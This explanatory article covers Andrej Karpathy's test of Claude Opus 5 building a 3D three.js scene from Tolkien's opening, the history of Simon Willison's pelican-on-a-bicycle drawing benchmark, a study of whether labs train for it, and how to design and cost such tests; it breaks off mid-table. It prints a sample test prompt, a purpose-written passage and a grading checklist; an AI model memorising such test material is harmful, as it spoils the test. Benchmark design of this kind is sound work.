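# Karpathy's Lord of the Rings test: asking Claude Opus 5 to build a 3D scene from a paragraph

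## What Karpathy asked for and what the model built

In August 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's language model, to turn the first paragraph of J. R. R. Tolkien's novel *The Lord of the Rings* into a 3D scene that runs in a web browser. The model worked for about two hours and wrote 5,500 lines of code for an animated scene of the hobbit Bilbo Baggins and his home. Karpathy posted the result on X on 1 August US time (2 August UTC) and suggested that language models are outgrowing an older, simpler test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

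Karpathy co-founded OpenAI. According to his website, he was director of AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and worked at OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, he later ran an education startup, Eureka Labs, and has worked at Anthropic since May 2026 on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He was therefore testing his own employer's product, eight days after it went on sale.

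### The run

Karpathy gave the model the paragraph and a budget of one million tokens, and asked it to render the scene in three.js. Language models read and write in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. Karpathy put the cost of the million tokens at about $10. The Decoder reports that figure as the cost of the whole run, but Karpathy's post gives it alongside the budget, and the model may have used fewer tokens than the budget allowed.

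The budget was small by the standards of that week, when other people were having Opus 5 build entire browser games. The Chinese report *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (新智元, 2026), which also covers Karpathy's run, lists a 3D game that used 690 million tokens and cost $423, and a cycling race that used 1.2 billion tokens and cost $863.

For those two hours the model ran as an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, writing files, running programs and reading the results until it stops. A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops, so software called a harness runs the loop. The harness gives the model tools, such as a browser and a way to take screenshots, and feeds each result back as new input.

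A similar run from the same week is easier to follow because the programmer Simon Willison published the transcript. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (2026), he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give a more expensive Anthropic model two old pictures and a short prompt for a 3D game about thieving raccoons. He told it not to ask him any design questions and left it to work alone. The model wrote a title page, built a basic version of the game, opened it in a browser and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. The raccoon was invisible in the phone-sized screenshot, so the model fixed that and then added a guard dog. Karpathy describes his own model alternating between writing and looking in the same way.

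Three.js is a library for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser using JavaScript, the usual programming language for web pages. A programmer describes shapes, positions them along three axes (x, y and z), and adds lights and a camera. The library then works out what the camera would see and redraws it many times a second. InternetUA's *Незграбно, але цікаво* (2026) mistranslated the library's name, reporting in Ukrainian that Karpathy had asked for three JavaScript versions of the text.

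Karpathy also describes the scene as procedural, meaning that code generates the shapes, textures and motion without loading ready-made models or images. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, contrasts this with ordinary 3D development, where people take objects from libraries, load textures as image files and leave the physics to an engine. In the Opus 5 demos from that time, code computes the points and surfaces while the program runs, the textures are also code, and one HTML file can hold everything.

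Willison's guard dog gives an idea of how this looks up close. Its body is a sphere, stretched lengthwise. The head is a smaller sphere, higher up and further forward, the tail is a thin cylinder, and a few lines of arithmetic swing the legs back and forth. (His game is only partly procedural, since he let the model order its wall and ground textures from an image generator.)

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It was the company's fourth Claude 5 release in less than two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* places it close to the top-tier Claude Fable 5 at half the price. It costs $5 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $25 per million output tokens, which it writes. At those rates, a million tokens cost between $5 and $25, and Karpathy's $10 would fit a mix of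 about three tokens read for every one written.

Opus 5 takes in text and images but outputs only text, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. So it could look at a screenshot of its scene, but it could change the scene only through code. It can also take in up to a million tokens at a single step. Karpathy's budget was also a million tokens, but it covered all the steps together.

The release post's most relevant claim for a 3D scene is "much stronger visual outputs". Anthropic supports it by quoting a customer who calls the model's animations, games and 3D work the best from any Opus model. An announcement from the vendor and a customer it chose to quote are weak evidence, but outsiders did see something similar. Kobsik describes a user who compared year-old output from Claude 4 Opus with new output from Opus 5. The user asked Opus 5 for a car on a dirt road, without textures, and got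 mud tracks, vegetation and layered lighting, whereas the same kind of request had produced flat blocks of colour a year earlier. The gap he shows is wide, though he selected the examples himself and nobody controlled how many attempts each model had.

Karpathy's scene dates from the summer of 2026. In late October, *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) reported meaningful improvements in 3D modelling from Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, so a newer model would probably do better with the same paragraph.

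### What the scene shows

The recording Karpathy posted shows Bag End, Bilbo's home, as a turf-covered dome, which immediately reminded some viewers of Peter Jackson's film version. Some windows float in the air, detached from the house. Small cubes flutter about, which one viewer took for bees or butterflies. Bilbo vanishes and reappears as if by magic, and there is a ring at the end.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 placed and animated the objects on its own, but the audio came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI-generated speech and other sound. This matters when judging the recording as a whole, because a good soundtrack can make rough visuals seem better. Karpathy also put the source code online, so other people can play the scene in their own browsers, read how the model built each part, and change it.

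The scene contains more than the paragraph Karpathy says he supplied. The first paragraph of Tolkien's first chapter is a single sentence, in which Bilbo announces a party for his eleventy-first birthday and there is "much talk and excitement in Hobbiton". It mentions neither a disappearance nor the ring. The second paragraph mentions Bilbo's "remarkable disappearance and unexpected return", but this refers to his journey in *The Hobbit*, when he left home without warning and came back about a year later. It doesn't mention the ring either. If Karpathy meant the prologue, which comes before the first chapter, the scene differs even more from the text, because the prologue begins with general remarks about hobbits.

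Karpathy may have pasted in more than one paragraph and described it loosely, or the model may have filled out a single sentence from memory, since its training data included the novel, the films and a great deal of writing about both. The ring suggests that at least some of the scene came from memory, because no version of the opening would have included it. Memory could also account for the vanishing. Later in the first chapter, Bilbo puts on the ring in front of his party guests and disappears by magic, so what looks like a clumsy reading of the second paragraph could be a recollection of that scene. The paired return fits the second paragraph a little better, but not by enough to settle the matter. In either case, the model had more to work with than one sentence about a party.

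### What Karpathy claimed

Karpathy attached four claims to the scene:

1. Language models are starting to outgrow the pelican drawing as a test.
2. It is impressive that a model can do this at all, since it has to place polygon shapes by their coordinates and write the code that animates them.
3. Models have so much "stamina and patience" that work nobody would ever have done by hand becomes nearly free, and this could lead to custom worlds that people enter as characters, like a short-lived *Grand Theft Auto* for any story they choose.
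4. Models cannot easily audit such work, because they do not take in video or play games efficiently, so Opus 5 had to rely on many screenshots and left mistakes in the scene.

The run supports some of these claims better than others. The scene shows that a model can place and animate shapes by coordinates, and anyone can check this in the code. The remark about auditing deserves some extra trust because it goes against the interest of Karpathy's employer, and the floating windows are the kind of mistake one would expect if it were true. The custom worlds are a forecast, and Karpathy asked for a rendering of a story, which is much less than a world in which the visitor plays a part. A single scene from a single model cannot show that the older pelican test has stopped working, because that depends on how the drawings of many models compare.

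Karpathy called the scene "kind of janky but fun", janky being slang for something shoddy that just about works. Benzinga made a larger claim in its headline, *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Has Moved Beyond Simple Prompts* (2026). That is an odd summary of the experiment, because the prompt was itself simple, just a paragraph and a request. In the passage Benzinga quotes, Karpathy wrote only that "we're starting to leave the territory" in which people test a model with the pelican.

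The Decoder calls Karpathy's test a "vibe test", an informal test whose result a person judges by looking at it, with no fixed scoring. Its summary also attributes to Karpathy the view that the result is more of a vibe check than a hard benchmark, but the article doesn't quote him saying this and later presents the point as its own. The label is still fair, because Karpathy showed one scene from one model, without a score or another model's result for comparison.

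## Why a drawing of a pelican no longer separates the best models

People were testing language models by asking them to draw well before Karpathy's scene. As in Karpathy's run, the model writes code, which another program turns into a picture. The best-known test of this kind uses a pelican, though one with a unicorn came before it.

### The unicorn and the pelican

Sébastien Bubeck led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research and had early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he recalls that his team began with mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but after every good answer they wondered whether the model had found it on the internet. One night he asked it to draw a unicorn, a favorite of his three-year-old daughter, in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in mathematical papers. The drawing was imperfect,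 but it had the horn, the tail and the other parts of a unicorn. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, because there is no sensible reason to draw one that way.

Bubeck wanted such an odd request because GPT-4's training data might include any published test along with its answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Google had hidden a code in its collection of tests, Big Bench, to reveal whether a model had been trained on them, and Bubeck says GPT-4 had learned the code.

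Bubeck concluded from the unicorn drawing that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one drawing, though he says his team confirmed it with further experiments. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, complained in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) of "really over-the-top claims" in the resulting paper. A safer conclusion is that if the model had never seen such a drawing, it must have put one together from what it had learned about unicorns and TikZ.

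Willison's *Pelicans on a bicycle* (25 October 2024) turned the idea into a test that anyone could repeat. His prompt was "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", and he has used it ever since. SVG is a text format that describes a flat picture as shapes and coordinates, and any web browser can display it. Willison chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was pretty sure that no SVG of a pelican on a bicycle was in the training data yet. He first tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

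### Drawing without looking

A few lines of SVG show why this was hard. Willison, in *159 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, printed part of a pelican that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew in April 2025. Without their colours and labels, four of its shapes look like this:

```
<circle cx="250" cy="400" r="70"/>
<circle cx="550" cy="400" r="70"/>
<path d="M 460 320 Q 380 200 300 270"/>
<circle cx="300" cy="270" r="35"/>
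```

The picture is 800 units wide and 500 high. SVG coordinates start at the top left corner, so a larger second coordinate means a lower position. The first two lines draw the wheels, two circles of the same size at the same height, 300 units apart. The third line draws the neck, a curve that starts inside the body at (460, 320), bends towards (380, 200) and stops at (300, 270). The last line draws the head, a circle centred on the end of the neck.

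The head and neck meet only because the model wrote 300 and 270 twice. If it had written 370 instead of 270 in the last line, the head would hang 100 units below the end of the neck, and the browser would draw it without an error message. The same file has a similar but smaller mistake that leaves the bicycle hovering just above the road. The wheels reach down to 474, including the thickness of the rim, but the ground begins at 477.5. Someone using a drawing program could see the gap and close it. In the pelican test, the model may plan in text before it starts, but it has to make dozens of numbers agree without seeing the picture.

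Bicycles are hard to draw. The frame has to reach both axles, the fork has to turn, and the pedals have to be where a rider's feet can reach them. Most people who try to draw a bicycle from memory get the frame wrong too. A pelican's legs also aren't suited to riding one, so the model has to invent a pose instead of copying a real one.

The test is easy for the person running it, however. A drawing usually costs a few cents and takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Judging it takes a glance and no expertise. For a long time, people were much better than the models at recognizing what the drawings showed. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew one of the best pelicans Willison had seen by then, but when he showed it the picture, it described a duck. Gemma 3n, a small Google model, misidentified its own pelican as a diagram of a molecule.

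### Two years of pelicans

The first drawings were crude. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew a bicycle made of two circles joined by a triangle, and on it a bird with a banana-shaped beak. In March 2025, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew a pelican and a bicycle whose parts looked disconnected. That month o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, drew a recognizable bird on a bicycle but put the pedals in the wrong place. When Willison asked it to think harder, it left the pedals out.

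By November 2025 there was one drawing Willison really liked, by GPT-5, in which the bicycle had all the right pieces and the pelican was visibly pedalling. But in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he still called the best models' efforts "laughably awful" and said that few models could get a bicycle the right shape.

The drawings improved greatly in 2026. On 17 February, Elon Musk complained that a pelican drawn by one of Anthropic's Opus models had both legs on the same side, loose handlebars and nothing connecting the pedals to the rear wheel. Two days later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a pelican with a leg on each side of the frame and a fish in the basket, as Willison records in *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better still in September. According to Willison's *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty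 interesting* (2026), its drawing at the lowest effort setting beat every GPT-5.6 drawing at any setting, though only the highest setting reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame.

In November 2026, three companies released new top models within about two weeks. In *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Willison was pleased with the pelicans from all of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon drew an elegant bird in a sailor hat on a "funky but workable" bicycle. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both got the frame and the legs right. He found only minor flaws, such as a pouch that didn't quite line up with the top of Fable's beak.

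Nearly all of this history relies on one man's visual judgment, and he usually runs a model once at each effort setting. That is weak evidence for ranking models of similar quality, but it is good enough to show the overall trend, because anyone can tell a seaside scene from two circles and a triangle.

Small models have lagged well behind. In April 2026 the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 drew two blue circles on a brown rectangle, with an orange blob for the bird. In May Willison tried 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model. He expected the larger files to draw better, but all the drawings were terrible.

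### Do the laboratories practise pelicans?

Models may be drawing better pelicans only because AI companies now train for the test. The prompt has long been well known. Google showed a pelican on a bicycle in its main annual presentation in May 2025, and Willison has published well over a hundred posts about the test. He originally chose the subject because no examples existed, which is no longer true.

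Willison answers that a company training for his test would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other creatures on other vehicles and see whether those were notably worse. He adds that training on his published collection would be a mistake, since most of those pelicans are bad. In the same post he quotes a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model to raise its score on a task.) The denial dates from 2025, so it can't cover how OpenAI trained its 2026 models.

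Willison carried out the threat in April 2026. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026), he compared a compressed model from the Chinese company Alibaba, small enough to run on his MacBook, with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Alibaba's model drew the better pelican. Opus got the bicycle frame wrong, and got it wrong in a different way when he tried again at its highest setting. Willison was a little suspicious that Alibaba had cheated, so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. He preferred Alibaba's flamingo too, which had sunglasses and a bow tie, and decided that the company wasn't cheating.

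*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026), a study of 1,008 drawings published on 18 July, is a much better check than one flamingo. Dylan Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's. He ran each prompt three times on four American models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, the model Karpathy used, because it came out six days later.

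Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every picture from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together, and Castillo used the average as the picture's score. He reasoned that if a laboratory had trained for the test, its pelicans, bicycles or pelicans on bicycles should stand out from its other drawings.

The plain averages gave no hint of this. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48. But a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, so a trained model might still do worse on bicycles. To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, a formula that splits each score into parts:

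score = laboratory + animal-and-vehicle combination + laboratory's pelican bonus + laboratory's bicycle bonus + laboratory's bonus for the exact pair

The laboratory term accounts for how well that company's model draws in general, and the combination term accounts for how hard each of the 48 subjects is for all the models. The bonuses measure how much better a laboratory does on pelicans, bicycles or the two together than its general skill and the subject's difficulty would predict.

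The pelican bonuses ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The bicycle bonuses ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the exact pair, the largest bonus was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so chance alone would give a result at least that large about one time in eight. Only Gemini's bicycle bonus passed the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.022. But Castillo ran 21 tests, so he should have expected about one to pass by chance. Gemini's result does not pass the stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests (0.05 divided by 21, or about 0.002).

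He also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and in no other pairing did every picture face the same way. But 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures faced right, as did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters and 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Cyclists' explanation for the bicycles is that people photograph them from the right because the chain and gears are on that side. Recurring details were common across the pairings. Every picture of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

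Willison, in a 2026 post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, called this an excellent piece of work and far more diligent than his own spot checks. Castillo lists several limits. The uncertainty on each bonus averages about 0.6 points either way, so a modest amount of special training could go undetected. He used only one judge and didn't check whether it would give the same marks twice. The word "plane" was a poor choice because some models took it to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on one.

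The formula also can't detect training on pelicans if all seven laboratories did it equally. Each bonus compares a laboratory with the average of the seven, so the combination term would absorb the improvement and every bonus would be zero. Only the plain averages provide evidence about this, and they are mildly reassuring. The pelican ranks below the heron and above the flamingo, the two birds most like it. If all seven laboratories had secretly trained on pelicans, it should have ranked above both.

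A laboratory might still train on SVG drawing in general, which Castillo calls "SVGmaxxing". He says his experiment can't detect this, because such training would raise the scores for all 48 subjects, just as a better model would. Willison's threat has the same weakness, because a model trained on all sorts of drawings would still pass if he switched to a flamingo.

Labs almost certainly do this kind of general training. Google advertised better SVG animation when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Jeff Dean, who leads its work on Gemini, posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. Willison says Google is the only lab he knows of whose staff have invested in SVG specifically. The method is also publicly known. He points to Surya Narreddi, who taught a mid-sized Alibaba model to paint watercolours in code using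 reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for good results.

Improving a model's drawing in general isn't cheating, since people need icons and diagrams, but it can make a good pelican a less reliable sign of the model's other abilities. Willison began the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, and was surprised to find that models that drew better pelicans were usually more useful for other work too. He declared that connection broken after the laptop result in April 2026, when a 21-gigabyte compressed model beat Anthropic's latest, because he very much doubted that the smaller model was more capable. Targeted training would explain the result, since a company can improve a model's drawing without improving much else. A single pair of drawings can't prove that this happened, but one clear counterexample is enough to make the pelican a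 poor guide to a model's general ability.

### Solved, or just saturated?

Some people think models still haven't mastered the pelican drawing. Critics who know bicycles complain of frames with no tube between the pedals and the rear wheel, forks that don't line up with the frame, and chains that miss the sprockets. Some drawings have an extra tube from the pedals to the front wheel, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Castillo's results support these critics, since his judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. OtherShrezzing, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, wrote in July 2026 that the pelicans had gone from an unrecognisable mess to unmistakable pelicans on bicycles, "rendered poorly, from every model".

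The best models have improved since then, but the faults haven't gone away. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong Chinese model from October, put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the bicycle frame. On 23 November the new GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that "doesn't look like it would steer", according to *Alt text*, Willison's collection of his image descriptions.

People who say the test is finished mostly don't dispute any of this. They argue that the pelican was useful for ranking models, and that choosing between two good pelicans is now a matter of taste. A test can be saturated, meaning the best models perform too similarly for it to rank them, without being solved, meaning the answers have nothing left to fix. For example, if every leading model drew the same crooked fork, the pelican test would be unsolved but still useless for choosing between them.

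The drawings have grown alike. OtherShrezzing noticed that they share a style although the prompt doesn't ask for one, and Willison agreed that models lean towards a red bicycle travelling from left to right, with blue sky and green grass. The remaining differences are often matters of style that can't be marked right or wrong. Willison remarks, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family used bold, bright colours and its GPT-6 family more muted ones. Such differences in style are consistent enough that he has used pelicans to guess which company made an anonymous model, but they don't show which model is better.

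Larger gaps in ability still show up in the drawings. When Google added Gemini 4 Neon to its range in November 2026, Willison thought its pelicans looked better than those of the cheaper Hydrogen and worse than those of Carbon. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, gave Hydrogen 54, Carbon 60 and Neon 61. Hydrogen came last in both rankings, but the top two were reversed. One point is too small a difference for either order to mean much. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, two points above Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only Argon put the feet on the correct sides.

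Karpathy's wording, that people are "starting to leave" this territory, therefore seems about right for August 2026. It was too early to say they had left, because a month later GPT-6 Astra still drew a clearly better pelican than GPT-5.6. By November the pelican test could still separate a leading model from a small or cheap one, but it was no longer much use for choosing among the leading models.

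Willison has also been looking for a harder test. He introduced a second, more detailed pelican prompt in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (2025), and three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to it with a brown pelican in breeding plumage. In November 2026, he said Gemini's pelicans had all been great for a while and added a three.js prompt that asks for Yonkers, a city just north of New York, to stand up as a giant robot and stomp around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn on real map data. GPT-6.2 Astra had just drawn him a good pelican on a good bicycle, but he thought it didn't turn Yonkers into a robot nearly as well as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon did.

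## Setting up the test: the passage, the wording and the budget

The pelican test is a nine-word prompt that anyone can paste into any model. To repeat Karpathy's run, a tester has to choose a passage, write a request, pick a harness and set a budget, and each choice affects the scene.

### The passage

A famous passage makes the result easy to judge. People who watched Karpathy's recording recognized Bag End and could see that its windows were in the wrong place. With an obscure story, they would have had to read the text first and then decide what the scene should look like.

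Using a famous passage also has a drawback, because Opus 5 can draw on material from its training as well as its input. The ring at the end of Karpathy's scene is one sign that it did. The turf-covered dome is another, because Tolkien's first sentence names Bag End without describing it. The dome may come from Jackson's films or from Tolkien's own books. *The Hobbit* puts Bilbo's home inside a hill, with a round door and round windows, and the prologue to *The Lord of the Rings* mentions old hobbit houses with turf roofs. All of these sources lie outside the sentence.

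The model might have built much the same scene if asked only for "the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*", without the paragraph.

A famous passage can still test how well a model builds, because a model that remembers a hobbit house from a film has to turn that picture into coordinates and moving parts. The floating windows suggest that this was hard. But a famous passage is a poor test of whether the model can read a description and work out what belongs in the scene. Even the building may be partly recall, because Bag End is so popular that someone may well have modelled it in three.js before.

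Tolkien's sentence is also an odd choice for a 3D scene because it describes almost nothing visible. A scene limited to the text would show some hobbits gossiping about a party. Claude has to invent or remember nearly everything else, so viewers can't check those details against the text.

One person who saw Karpathy's post gave Opus 5 roughly the first page and a half of William Gibson's 1984 science-fiction novel *Neuromancer* as a test of interpretation. The model made a scene but refused to use the text word for word, citing copyright. Tolkien's novel is also under copyright, and Karpathy mentioned no refusal, so the two requests may have differed in what they asked the model to display. Such a refusal could spoil a comparison between models, because if one displayed the author's words and another declined, viewers would be judging the companies' copyright policies along with the graphics.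 *Neuromancer* has no film as well known as Jackson's, so the model had fewer pictures to copy, but a novel that famous is almost certainly in the training data.

A recent text would avoid the problem if it was published after the model's knowledge cutoff, which varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, that model's cutoff is May 2026 and Claude Fable 5's is January, so a story published in March 2026 would be new to Fable 5 and possibly familiar to Opus 5. An unpublished passage is safer, and a tester can write one in ten minutes, but it stays safe only until the tester posts it. The code for Karpathy's own scene has been public since August 2026, so any model trained later may have seen a finished answer to his test.

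A tester who wants to keep Tolkien can find out how much the model is recalling by changing the input and leaving everything else alone:

| Input | What would point to recall |
|---|---|
| The title of the novel and no text | The scene looks the same as the one made from the text |
| Tolkien's sentence with new names for the people and places | The house is still a turf-covered dome |
| Tolkien's sentence, with Bilbo living in a lighthouse | The lighthouse is missing, or has a round green door |
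| A new passage about a birthday party | A ring appears |

The lighthouse is the most useful of these because a model that reads the passage carefully would build something different from one that only recognizes the book. With the original sentence, both could produce the same house.

A larger version could follow Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles. The tester would write passages that combine four events (someone announces a party, comes home after a year, loses a key or mends a clock) with four homes (a burrow under a hill, a lighthouse, a houseboat and a top-floor flat). One of the 16 passages, the party in the burrow, is close to Tolkien's. If a model does much better on that passage than its results on the other party and burrow passages would predict, memory is probably helping it. With three runs of each passage at $10 a run, the grid would cost $480 per model and take 96 hours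 of working time, though the runs could be done in parallel. Using two events and two homes would cut the cost to $120 but give a much rougher answer.

### The wording

Karpathy described his request but doesn't appear to have published it. The Decoder and Benzinga both paraphrase it, and people who looked for the exact prompt didn't find it. Neither outlet names the harness or its settings. Anyone can run the scene from the source code he posted, but the test can't be repeated without the exact prompt, harness and settings.

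The wording probably contained no special trick, since at least one other person took up the idea and made a scene that a viewer thought was as good or better. Without it, though, a tester who gets a better scene from a newer model can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model. The missing details include:

- which paragraph Karpathy pasted in, and whether he named the book
- whether he asked for an animation or the model decided to make one
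- which tools the model had
- how much effort he told it to use
- whether this was his first attempt, and whether he stepped in along the way.

Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Opus 5 has five levels and uses "high" unless the user changes it. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that the model sometimes scores worse on benchmarks at the maximum level. Willison (2026) reports an extreme case with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model. When asked to draw a pelican at maximum effort, it used 128,000 tokens on reasoning, at a cost of $1.28, and reached its token limit before drawing anything. One level lower, it drew a good pelican for 5.74 cents.

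Results also vary between runs with identical settings, because models generate text partly at random. The first pelican that Willison (2026) got from Opus 5 sat on a bicycle without wheels, and the second attempt was better. A tester should therefore run each model several times and either show every scene or decide beforehand which one will count.

The website *LLM Racing Games* shows what a repeatable three.js test looks like. Its author prints the full prompt for a 3D racing game, which asks for a car, a track, a lap counter and a speed display in a single HTML file. Every model runs in the same harness, OpenCode, and checks its game in a browser. The author then plays the game and reports what is wrong, in exactly three rounds and without suggesting fixes. If a late improvement breaks the game, the earlier version counts. These rules leave one large gap, since the player's bug reports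 differ from game to game and a sharp-eyed player helps the model more. (The prompt itself came from Claude, and the author admits to never having read it.)

Karpathy's test could do without the bug reports, because he describes the model as working alone. A repeatable request for it might read:

> Use three.js to build an animated 3D scene of the passage below. Show the events in order, and add nothing that contradicts the passage. Put everything in one HTML file that loads no models, images or recordings. The scene should start by itself and last about a minute.

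The request leaves out the title and author to avoid prompting the model to work from memory. The ban on recordings rules out a soundtrack like the one in Karpathy's video. The request also doesn't specify cameras, lighting or style, because a tester who specifies those learns less about what the model would choose.

The passage should then give the model plenty to get right or wrong. Here is one written for the purpose:

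> An hour before dawn, Odile Marr came down the iron stairs of the salt works with a lantern in each hand, one green and one white. She hung the green one on the gate. The tide was out, and a blue rowing boat lay on its side in the mud. A bell rang three times. A heron flew up out of the boat, and Odile put out the white lantern.

Before running any model, the tester turns the passage into a list of what the scene must contain:

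| Aspect | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Objects | A woman, a building with iron stairs, a gate, two lanterns, a rowing boat, a bell that the viewer can see or hear, a heron |
| Colour and light | One green lantern and one white, a blue boat, a dark sky |
| Position | The green lantern ends up on the gate; the boat lies on its side; the heron starts inside it |
| Order | Odile comes down the stairs and hangs up the green lantern; the bell rings three times; the heron leaves; the white lantern goes out |
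| Implied by the text | Mud surrounds the boat, with no water under it; Odile still holds the white lantern when the bell rings; the green lantern stays lit |

The last row best distinguishes careful reading from a general impression of a harbour at night, because a model could build every object correctly and still show both lanterns unlit. Odile's clothes and the shape of the roof aren't on the list, so the model can choose them freely. Writing the list first matters because a tester looking at a handsome scene can easily decide that the missing heron wasn't so important.

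### What a million tokens pay for

Karpathy's figures fit the list price of Opus 5 if a quarter of the tokens were output and the harness paid full price for all the input:

```
750,000 input tokens  x  $5 per million  =  $3.75
250,000 output tokens x $25 per million  =  $6.25
total                                      $10.00
```

A total of 250,000 tokens is also consistent with the two-hour limit. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens a second, so writing that many would take about 79 minutes and leave some 40 minutes for loading pages and taking screenshots. At that speed, it could have written at most about 380,000 tokens in two hours, unless several copies were working at once.

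The finished code accounts for only a small part of this. Willison (2026) ran a 4,279-line Python file through the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7, the program that splits text into tokens, and got 56,118 tokens, or about 13 a line. If Opus 5 splits text the same way and Karpathy's lines are about as long, 5,500 lines come to roughly 72,000 tokens. Scene code is full of coordinates, which may take more tokens than ordinary code, so anything from 55,000 to 110,000 is plausible. At 72,000 tokens, writing the final code once would use 7% of the budget, cost $1.80 and take 23 minutes.

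Karpathy didn't publish a log of the run, so this breakdown of how the rest of the budget was used is inferred from the totals. If a quarter of the budget was output, about 180,000 output tokens remain for reasoning, code that the model later replaced and commands to its tools. The input would include screenshots, error messages, files that the model reopened and descriptions of the tools. The descriptions for Anthropic's standard set of browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

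The bill also depends on how often the model had to process its earlier work again. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole history at every step, and Anthropic charges for it as input. Caching makes this much cheaper. Anthropic stores the part of the history it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal input price when the harness resends it, which for Opus 5 is $0.50 per million tokens. Storing it for five minutes costs $6.25 per million, a quarter more than ordinary input. If 700,000 of Karpathy's 750,000 input tokens had come from the cache and the other 50,000 were new material to store, his million tokens would have cost about $7. Nearly all of that would be for output, which caching doesn't make cheaper.

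It isn't clear whether Karpathy's million tokens included the conversation history resent with each request. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which describes a feature for giving Claude a token budget, shows how much difference this makes even in a short job. In its example, Claude uses three requests to check some code for security problems. It writes 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results, so the feature counts 19,000 tokens. But the harness sends about 20,800 tokens of input over the three requests, most of them more than once, so the bill covers nearly 36,000 tokens.

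The gap grows quickly in a longer run. Suppose the model takes 100 steps and each adds 10,000 new tokens, for a million in all. The harness resends 10,000 tokens at the second step, 20,000 at the third, and so on up to 990,000 at the last:

```
10,000 x (1 + 2 + ... + 99) = 49.5 million tokens
```

Those re-sent tokens would cost $247.50 at the full input price or $24.75 from the cache, on top of about $10 for the new ones. A harness can reduce this cost by replacing old parts of the history with a summary.

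Neither way of counting tokens fits Karpathy's description well. If the million included resent tokens, about 14 requests with the finished code in the history would have used up the budget, and he says the model relied on many screenshots, which suggests more requests than that. If it covered only new tokens, rereading the history should have pushed the bill above $10. The $10 figure is probably a quick conversion of a million tokens into dollars, and the true cost could have been several times higher or somewhat lower.

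The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other projects. The cheapest are pelican drawings, such as those Willison got from Sonnet 5.5 and, for 20.31 cents, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Deedy (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had built a playable alpine valley in about half an hour and 2,500 lines of code. The largest projects are the two Opus 5 games in the report by 新智元, the first of which may be Matt Shumer's widely copied shooter.

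| Project | Tokens | Cost | Cost per million tokens |
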